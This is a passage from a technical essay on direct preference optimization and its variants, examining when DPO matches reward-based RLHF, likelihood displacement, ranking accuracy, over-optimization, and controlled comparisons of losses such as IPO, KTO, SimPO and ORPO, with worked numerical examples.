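Training on the lopsided data with DPO makes the policy worse, even though the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, their number is unlimited and DPO finds the exact minimum of its loss. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward can't lower the average reward if it finds its optimum, because leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty. To resolve the conflict between B and C, reinforcement learning weighs each response by how often the policy would write it, while DPO weighs each pair by how often people compared it.

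The example shows that more data would not always make the two routes agree. But it is an extreme case, because a single weight ties B to C. A model with billions of weights has much more freedom, and we can't tell from the example how often real training runs into such conflicts.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. With no restriction they could absorb all of it and leave the policy untrained, so AuxDPO requires that

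$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

when averaged over prompts. If the policy stays close to the reference model, adding such a $\delta$ to the reward doesn't change which policy is best. In the example, the condition means that B and C must have the same $\delta$. Setting it to 1.5 for both and 0 for A, with $\theta$ at −0.5, reproduces the rewards 0, 1 and 2 exactly, so it no longer matters which pairs are common.

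The policy then moves in the right direction, but not far enough. With a beta of 1, the best policy has $\theta$ at about −1, twice as far from the start. The policy does not move far enough because the theory behind AuxDPO assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy near the reference model. With a beta of 10, AuxDPO gives a $\theta$ of −0.050, and the best value is −0.053.

In practice, the method uses two extra numbers per comparison and adds a penalty for violating the condition on the training data. A large language model usually has many more weights than the dataset has responses, and in that case the extra numbers generally must all be zero to satisfy the condition exactly. The repair probably works in such cases only because the penalty allows small violations.

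AuxDPO outperformed DPO in experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. After training on UltraFeedback, the model answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training. After training on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. The experiments compared AuxDPO with other direct losses but not with reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether it closes the gap with reinforcement learning that motivated it.

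### Weak policies and weak reward models

The reward model can have the same limitation as the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. It scores a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
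|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO is optimal, and the reward-model route may be worse |
| **Policy cannot** | The reward-model route finds the best available policy, and DPO may be worse | Either can win, but they tie if both can express the same rewards |

The example above falls in the bottom left cell. Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the policy during training, doesn't always help there, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the reinforcement learning objective. It can help when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO beats both the reward-model route and ordinary DPO.

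One argument for training a separate reward model is that the policy usually has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to generate the first word before the rest exists. Suppose people simply prefer responses that name a source. The reward model needs to detect whether a response names one. The policy needs the right probability for each opening word, which depends on how likely the reference model is to name a source after that word. A small reward model may therefore be adequate where a policy of the same size is not, and in such cases training a separate reward model has the advantage.

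The experiments with GPT-2-large fit the table. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, reinforcement learning with the true reward beat online DPO. When the whole policy could train but the reward model could train only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. The models were small, and the limitations were deliberate.

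The 2023 sentiment experiment has been cited as evidence that DPO beats PPO when the reward model is weak. A weak reward model is at best a partial explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward.

### Limited data and imperfect optimization

Shi and colleagues have a separate argument for reward models when data are scarce. Suppose a reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. A method that looks for a reward with few relevant features can then estimate it from $n$ comparisons with a squared error of roughly

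$$\frac{k \ln d}{n} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{d}{n}$$

DPO can't use this shortcut because the policy's targets combine the reward with the reference model's output probabilities, so they depend on many features even if the reward depends on only a few.

The size of the advantage depends on $k$. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, the first formula is about 49 times smaller. But the paper cites a finding that 4.2–7.5% of features matter in an effective reward model. At that rate, the first formula is only 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller, ignoring constants.

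The proof also covers only responses of two tokens and takes the weights for the second token as known. The faster rate comes from a method that generally requires too much computation to be practical. The practical alternative has an error bound of $\sqrt{k \ln d / n}$, which shrinks more slowly. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only once there are around $d^2$ comparisons, or 17 million for 4,096 features, and by then the practical method's error bound is worse than DPO's. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't use either method.

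The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage was larger with fewer comparisons. Both started from GPT-2-large and used the same training settings.

With only one judgement per pair, the loss may also have no minimum. If C won its only comparison with A and no other data constrain the two, the loss keeps falling as C's lead grows. Reward models have the same problem, but developers usually stop training them after one pass, when the reward gaps are still finite. Reinforcement learning then balances those gaps against the KL penalty. In DPO, the stopping point determines both the rewards and the policy. Lambert says that the data and beta determine how far a DPO policy ends up from the reference model. With one judgement per pair, the step size and the number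 of passes can matter just as much.

### A reference model that favors the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence has another condition, which they say developers often violate. From the formula for the optimal policy,

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y^w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^l \mid x)} = \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)}{\beta}$$

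If the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, the right-hand side can be negative, and then even the optimal policy favors that response. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and reward-based training have the same objective if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the data.

The running example violates this condition when beta is 4, because the reward-based optimum still gives A a higher probability than C (0.41 versus 0.27). The first term for C over A is −0.916, and the reward gap adds only 0.5.

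To see what DPO does, suppose people compare every pair many times and choose as the Bradley–Terry model says. With $g$ as the implicit reward gap between C and A, the average loss on that pair is

$$-0.881 \ln \sigma(g) - 0.119 \ln\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 0.881$, so $g = 2$. The policy must then multiply the reference model's odds of C over A, 0.4, by $e^{2/4}$, which gives 0.66. The same calculation for B gives probabilities of 0.41 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.27 for C. If the policy can assign any probabilities, these are exactly the reward-based optimum, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails.

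Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the derivation's algebra works whatever the sign. Their proof that equivalence breaks down considers only records in which the preferred response wins. In such data, a larger lead for C always lowers the loss, so the reward-based optimum can't be the minimum. But this would also be true if the reference model favored C. Because the argument never uses the condition, it would rule out equivalence in every case, including those where they claim to prove it. Their proof that equivalence holds in those cases relies on data with both outcomes in the right proportions, and with such data the condition is unnecessary.

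They also argue that DPO can get stuck before it favors C because its gradient becomes weak. With beta at 4, the implicit gap is 3.67 by the time C and A are equally probable, and the weight on another win for C is only 0.025. But by then the policy already predicts that C will win 97.5% of comparisons, when the true figure is 88%. The policy has passed the optimum, so the gradient should be weak.

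Both methods leave A more probable than C in this example. DPO increases the probability of C relative to A, but this may not be enough to put C ahead. A trained model therefore won't always favor what people prefer, but the objection doesn't refute the equivalence.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct violate their condition with beta at 0.1. This number is hard to interpret because their average reward gap is only about 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would pick the preferred response just 50.5% of the time with that gap, so the scores were probably on some other scale. With gaps this small, the figure mostly measures how often the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability. That often happens simply because every extra token lowers the probability of a whole response, so a good long answer can easily be less probable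 than a bad short one.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires the preferred response to lead by an extra margin:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. For whole responses, this formula needs some rescaling. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.5, the inverse of the response's probability is about $10^{30}$. With a margin that large, every pair would have a weight of almost exactly 1, and the loss would lose the weighting that keeps DPO stable.

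On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, CPO won 26.6% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, and DPO won 25.1%. When the researchers damaged the reference model by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, CPO won 27.6% and DPO won 17.2%. This is a reason to be wary of starting DPO from a poor model. It isn't evidence against the equivalence of DPO and reward-based training, because the researchers didn't run reward-based training from the same damaged model.

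## How direct losses shift probabilities

The DPO loss depends only on how much training has changed the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Suppose the data contain only wins for C over B, and beta is 1. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loss starts at 0.69. If training lowers C to 0.1 and B to 0.03, A rises to 0.87. The implicit rewards are then ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 for C and ln(0.03/0.3) = −2.30 for B, so the gap is 1.61 and the loss has dropped to 0.18. But C, the best response, has lost half its probability, and the average true reward has fallen from 0.7 to 0.23.

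A policy that keeps A at 0.5 and gives B 0.12 and C 0.38 has the same loss and an average reward of 0.88. No comparison in the data includes A, so the loss doesn't favor this policy over the bad one. Measuring the KL divergence wouldn't reveal the problem either. The bad policy is 0.34 nats from the reference model, about as far as the best policy for a beta of 1, which has an average reward of 1.35.

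### How a preferred response loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the loss on a dataset $D$ but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y_i^w \mid x_i) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y_i^w \mid x_i)$$

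Displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, such as a paraphrase of C, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as A.

A policy with one adjustable score per response would not have this problem. Each update would raise C's score and lower B's by the same amount, which always makes C more probable. In a language model, however, the responses share weights. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two. For one-token responses, a DPO update on C over B moves $h$ in the direction $W_C - W_B$, which changes every token's score in proportion to

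$$\langle W_z,\; W_C - W_B \rangle$$

Suppose C has the vector (1, 0), B has (1, 1) and A has (−1, −0.8). The first number might represent refusing a request, which B and C both do and A does not. Subtracting B's vector from C's cancels this number and leaves (0, −1). Moving $h$ by 1.61 in that direction lowers B's score by 1.61, leaves C's unchanged and raises A's by 1.29. After rescaling, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.87, 0.03 and 0.10, as in the opening example. The update has nothing to do with refusal, because B and C don't differ in that respect.

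C's probability falls whenever its score rises by less than the probability-weighted average rise across all tokens. Razin and colleagues explain that this can happen when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, or when other probable tokens have vectors that point along the difference between those two. Their analysis also lets the token vectors change during training, which the example does not.

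One experiment tested this by training a model on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
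| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The third row is harmless, since the probability went to the same word without a capital. In the other rows, the two answers had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to long responses, conflicts between training examples or a lack of model capacity. None of these is necessary, because the effect appears with one prompt and one token.

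### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

In the more worrying experiment, which used whole responses, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals counted as better than non-refusals, and if both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the better one. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs.

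Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no other goal, such as keeping the models helpful, that could explain the drop.

The likely reason is that the models already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on those pairs makes a model favor one wording of a refusal over another. If both wordings become less likely, the lost probability can shift to compliant responses. Choosing the winner at random among responses of the same kind gave similar results. The pairs were sampled from the models being trained, so on-policy sampling alone doesn't prevent displacement.

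To find the harmful pairs, the researchers derived a similarity score from their theory. Let $H^w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H^l$ the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^w, H^l \rangle - \lVert H^w \rVert^2$$

In the full theory, each pair of hidden vectors has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

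The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from different points in the ranking by CHES. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher CHES, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was not a useful predictor of these changes. CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one, because its sum has more terms, so the researchers divided out the lengths before using CHES as a filter.

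Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest adjusted scores stopped the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a term to the loss that raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, though refusals rose less.

Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive when people have written the labels. For this task, a developer could probably get most of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, since these tended to have the lowest scores. CHES would be more useful where there is no such obvious label, but the experiment doesn't test that. The theory also assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, and it describes only the direction of change at a given moment. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common.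 DPO has improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that much displacement is benign.

Later work confirmed the effect on ordinary data and proposed a change to the loss instead of the dataset. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that average log-probabilities of preferred responses also fell on UltraFeedback's test set. Their method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

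$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y^l)\big)$$

With $f$ at 0.9, the loss is 0.22 for the bad policy from the opening example and 0.20 for the policy that raises C to 0.38, a small difference in the right direction. The researchers prove that a step of their method gives preferred responses more probability than a step of DPO does whenever the gradients of the two log-probabilities point in broadly the same direction. This condition held for 71.4% of test pairs for a Llama 3 8B model before preference training. However, their method produces a smaller gap between preferred and rejected responses than DPO does. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

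The derivation of DPO also no longer applies after this change, because the normalizing term $Z$ cancels only if both implicit rewards have the same weight. One of the paper's illustrations is also poor. In this pair from UltraFeedback, both responses are "Female.", so DPO's gradient is exactly zero and the pair is useless for training but can't displace anything.

### A lower loss and the same order

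DPO can also reduce its loss without making the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. The accuracy of the implicit reward instead compares how the two probabilities have changed from the reference model. In the opening example, C is more probable than B after training, so the pair counts as correctly ranked even though C's probability has halved.

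Most of the tuned models tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four such models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly when responses were compared by total probability, and 53–54% when compared by the average per token. The total-probability figures are below 50% partly because preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their probability.

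To see why a lower loss need not change the order, let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable the rejected response is under the reference model. DPO has put the pair in the right order if and only if

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\ln \sigma(\beta c)$$

For C over A, $c = \ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$, so with beta at 1 the loss must fall below 0.34 before C becomes more probable than A. A policy with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.43, but A is still more probable. Real responses can be much further apart in log-probability. If the preferred response has 50 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1, $c$ is about 50. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on that pair would have to fall below 0.007.

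Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run they show in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly by the time the validation loss was lowest. It mostly widened the gap between responses that were already in the right order.

They compare the measured accuracies with what perfect training would achieve. Their middle estimate of that ideal accuracy is 93% or more for most models. This comparison makes DPO look worse than it is, because nobody would want to train a real model until it had moved as far as the ideal policy on every pair. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer the first response. With 88% agreement and a beta of 0.1, that factor is about 450 million.

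Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor measure of quality, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as one. Even the exact optimum can rank the worse response higher, as it does for A and C when beta is 4. But these results do rule out the common explanation that DPO works mainly by correcting the order of pairs. DPO improves models people use while leaving most wrongly ordered pairs still in the wrong order, so the improvement must come mainly from how the updates affect other responses.

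### Over-optimization without a reward model

The same reliance on other responses makes over-optimization possible, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Its implicit reward gives a value to every response, including those nobody compared. In the opening example, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.18 while the true reward fell by two thirds. During reinforcement learning, a policy that moved towards A would start generating A, and the reward model would score it. DPO gets no such correction because it generates no responses during training.

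DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is weaker than it looks. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a review of preference methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during the training that leads to it. PPO subtracts a penalty for each response the policy generates, whereas beta in DPO affects only the responses being compared.

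Chen and colleagues observed the result in Pythia 2.8B. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's output to a baseline at several points during a single pass through the data. At first, this win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. Later the win rate fell, although ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on held-out pairs was still falling. Held-out loss would have revealed ordinary overfitting, but here a developer who kept the version with the lowest held-out loss would have trained for too long.

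According to Raheja and Pochhi, the 2024 study that fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to direct methods also found that quality could decline before the first pass through the training data ended. The practical remedy is to generate responses from several saved versions of the model and have people or a trusted judge compare them.

### A pair that one side always wins

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from 2023, addresses another way DPO can push probabilities too far. If everyone prefers C to B, then $\alpha$ is 1 and the ideal odds of C over B are infinite, so training keeps widening the gap between them. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because infinity raised to the power $1/\beta$ is still infinite.

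Unanimous preferences are probably rare, but most datasets have only one judgement per pair, and the loss is the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues distinguish between them. If people really are unanimous, the infinite ratio is the intended solution to the objective, but if there is only one vote, $\alpha$ needs a better estimate.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. As Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives it, the loss for one pair is

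$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The log-ratio gap now has a finite target, and the loss penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short. With beta at 1, the target is 0.5, so training stops once it has multiplied the odds of C over B by 1.65. Raheja and Pochhi write the loss with a target of $1/\beta$, which is twice as large, so the same beta can set different targets in different programs.

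If C wins a share $p$ of many comparisons with B, each win pulls the gap towards 0.5 and each loss pulls it towards −0.5. The best gap is the average of these targets over all the comparisons, $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$.

| Share of wins | DPO's gap, beta 1 | IPO's gap, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.38 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.5 |

A few unanimous pairs therefore can't dominate training. But IPO loses the link between the gap and a Bradley–Terry reward, and training favors a vastly better response hardly more than one that wins 88% of the time.

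IPO doesn't solve displacement, because its loss depends on the same ratio. With the vectors from the earlier example, it reaches a loss of zero when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.66, 0.16 and 0.18. C still loses probability and A still gains it, but less than before. Razin and colleagues saw displacement in their IPO experiments as well.

### KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) removes the need for pairs. It learns from responses that someone has marked as good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that a chat service collects. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The loss for a response is

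$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z)\big] & \text{if it is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta z - \hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $z$, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, is the reference point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer count bad responses more heavily, or compensate for having many more votes of one kind.

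Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model, which saves memory. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^w|}\ln \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^l|}\ln \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Averaging over tokens is meant to stop training from favoring length for its own sake, and it can reverse the order of two responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −6.9, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have −10.2, but the second response has the higher average, −0.51 compared with −0.69. Without a reference model, though, only the step size and the stopping point limit how far the policy moves.

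Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also has no reference model, and it merges preference training with the earlier stage of learning from demonstrations:

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\frac{1}{|y^w|}\ln \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)}$$

where $\bar p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The first term raises the probability of the preferred response, as ordinary training on demonstrations would, and the second compares the two responses.

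The next table applies each loss to the two policies from the start of this section. It treats every response as one token and sets $\beta$ to 1, $\gamma$ to 0.5, ORPO's $\lambda$ to 0.1, both KTO weights to 1 and DPO-Shift's $f$ to 0.9. For KTO, C is marked good and B bad. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | Before training (C at 0.20) | C falls to 0.10, A rises to 0.87 | C rises to 0.38, A stays at 0.50 |
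|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IPO | 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| SimPO | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| KTO | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| ORPO | 1.71 | 2.33 | 0.97 |

DPO, IPO and SimPO each give the harmful and helpful policies the same loss. IPO's loss has gone up because both policies overshoot its target. KTO and DPO-Shift give the helpful policy a lower loss, but the harmful policy's loss is still lower than it would be with no training. Only ORPO's loss rises when C loses probability, because of its first term.

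A developer can add the same kind of term to DPO, as Razin and colleagues did in their refusal experiment. But the term raises the probability of every preferred response, including those that were only the better of two bad ones. Training on demonstrations has the same weakness, which comparisons were supposed to avoid.

### Ties

All the pairwise losses above require each pair to have a winner. Developers often discard near-ties, and the Llama 3 and Qwen2 teams selected pairs with a clear difference for DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that give ties their own probability.

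The first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that people don't notice a difference below some threshold $a$. If $d$ is the reward gap, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(d-a)$, the second wins with probability $\sigma(-d-a)$, and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

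$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

The researchers chose $a = \ln 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 1, as between B and A, the better response wins 48% of the time and ties 42% of the time under Rao and Kupper's model, and wins 39% and ties 47% under Davidson's. Putting implicit rewards into either model gives a loss with two parts, one that widens the gap when a win is recorded and one that pulls it back towards zero when a tie is recorded.

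With ordinary DPO, adding near-ties made translation and summarization worse at almost every distance from the reference model. It also kept the policy closer to that model, which makes sense because an ideal policy keeps the reference model's odds between two responses when opinion is evenly split. With either of the new losses, adding ties did not cause this drop in performance.

The ties in these experiments came from automatic scores, not from people who said they had no preference. In translation, for example, the two outputs with the closest quality scores counted as a tie. Avoiding harm is also a modest benefit, since discarding the ties does that too. The new losses seem most useful where a developer has already paid for the information in the ties, or where a model should learn that two answers are equally acceptable. A tie still constrains only the ratio between the probabilities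 of two responses, so it can't prevent probability from shifting to a third.

### Whether the variants help

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) recommend SimPO as the default for most developers, but Li (2026) recommends plain DPO, after a controlled comparison in which no alternative did significantly better than DPO and SimPO did much worse.

The review's case rests on published scores for Llama-3-8B. The length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 are 31.5% for SimPO, 28.4% for PPO, 26.3% for ORPO, 25.1% for DPO, 24.8% for IPO and 23.6% for KTO. The review includes no experiments of its own, so differences in data and tuning could explain much of the spread. The source of the scores is also unclear, because the table cites the papers that introduced each method, and those on PPO, DPO and IPO are older than Llama 3. The review also attributes mode collapse (a loss of variety in the responses) to a KL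 penalty that is too strong, but one of its tables attributes it to a penalty that is too weak. I would not choose a loss based on this evidence.

Li trained every method with the same code, data and optimizer. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li compared DPO with 19 alternatives, running each five times.

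DPO averaged 49.8% correct. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPOP, a variant of DPO, averaged 53.6%, but neither differed significantly from DPO after a correction for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO, at 38.2%, differed significantly.

The alternatives could still be better. A gain of 4.1 points failed the test, so the study could easily have missed gains of that size. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one point, which can't be right with five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO. Li also writes that 12 of the 20 methods finished with identical losses in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the varying accuracies listed for every method.

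SimPO's poor result may be due more to its settings than its formula. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. To satisfy that margin, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 5, which makes its typical token about 148 times as probable. Almost no pair gets close, so nearly every pair keeps a weight of about 0.62 throughout training, whereas DPO's weights fall as the model learns to separate the responses.

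The other main finding is that the ranking of the methods changed with model size. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. The first four columns count only answers in the required format, and the last column uses a more flexible rule for finding the answer in the text.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
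| Demonstrations | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO goes from last place to first, which Li attributes to scale. But much of this change depends on how answers are formatted. The 3-billion-parameter starting model solved 62.9% of the problems under the flexible rule and 10.7% under the strict one, so the strict scores mostly measure formatting. At 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first and SimPO second to last under the flexible rule. Under the strict rule, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points on 1,319 problems, which could be chance. A bug in the data-loading code also made repeated runs identical, and Li reran the experiments with a fix only for the two middle model sizes.

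The evidence is stronger that the value of demonstrations changes with model size. Training on demonstrations beat every direct preference loss at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but came last at 7 billion under both rules. Perhaps the largest model's own solutions were already about as good as the ones it was copying. Training for the largest models updated only a small set of added weights, but Li found little difference between this method and full training at 3 billion parameters.

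The choice of training method hardly mattered outside GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K and by 0.5 points on harder competition problems. A version of GRPO, which trains on newly generated responses, scored highest on GSM8K at 58.0%, but took about four times as long as DPO.

Li's study covers one model family and one kind of training task with checkable answers. It didn't test several of the variants on the problems they were designed for, such as learning from unpaired votes or curbing length in open-ended writing. DPO is still a sensible starting point for a developer with ordinary preference pairs. Variants are best tested at the model size and on the task the developer plans to use, with each variant's settings tuned separately. The data may matter more than the loss. The review cites a 2024 study in which better preference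 data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

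## Where the compared responses and labels come from

The last two sections described losses for a given set of pairs, but a developer also has to choose which model writes the responses, which responses to compare, and who or what picks the winner. In offline training, all the pairs exist before training starts, and other models often wrote the responses. In on-policy (or online) training, the model writes its own responses as it learns, so the data change as the model does. Iterative training falls in between. The current model writes a large batch of responses, people or a reward model label them, the model trains on the batch, and the cycle repeats a few times.

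Offline pairs save money because any number of models can train on them, but a model may spend its training learning to choose between responses it would never write.

### One round of online DPO

DPO is usually an offline method, but its loss works with any two responses and a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the steps of an online version:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
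2. A reward model scores them.
3. The program pairs the highest-scoring response (preferred) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected).
4. The policy takes a DPO step on these pairs, and the next round starts with new responses.

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and its first four responses are A, A, B and C. In the resulting pair, C is preferred over A. The same update as in the DPO section changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. The chance that the next four responses include C rises from 59% to 83%.

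This version has a flaw that the offline one needn't have. People would choose A over C 12% of the time, and those choices stop the implicit reward gap from growing beyond 2. A program that always picks the higher-scoring response never picks A, so the gap can keep growing. Picking the winner at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability, would restore the limit.

According to the guide, online DPO also removes distribution shift, the mismatch between the training data and the responses the policy generates. It does this for the policy's training data, but the reward model was trained on older responses and may score the new ones inaccurately.

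### Responses that the data leave out

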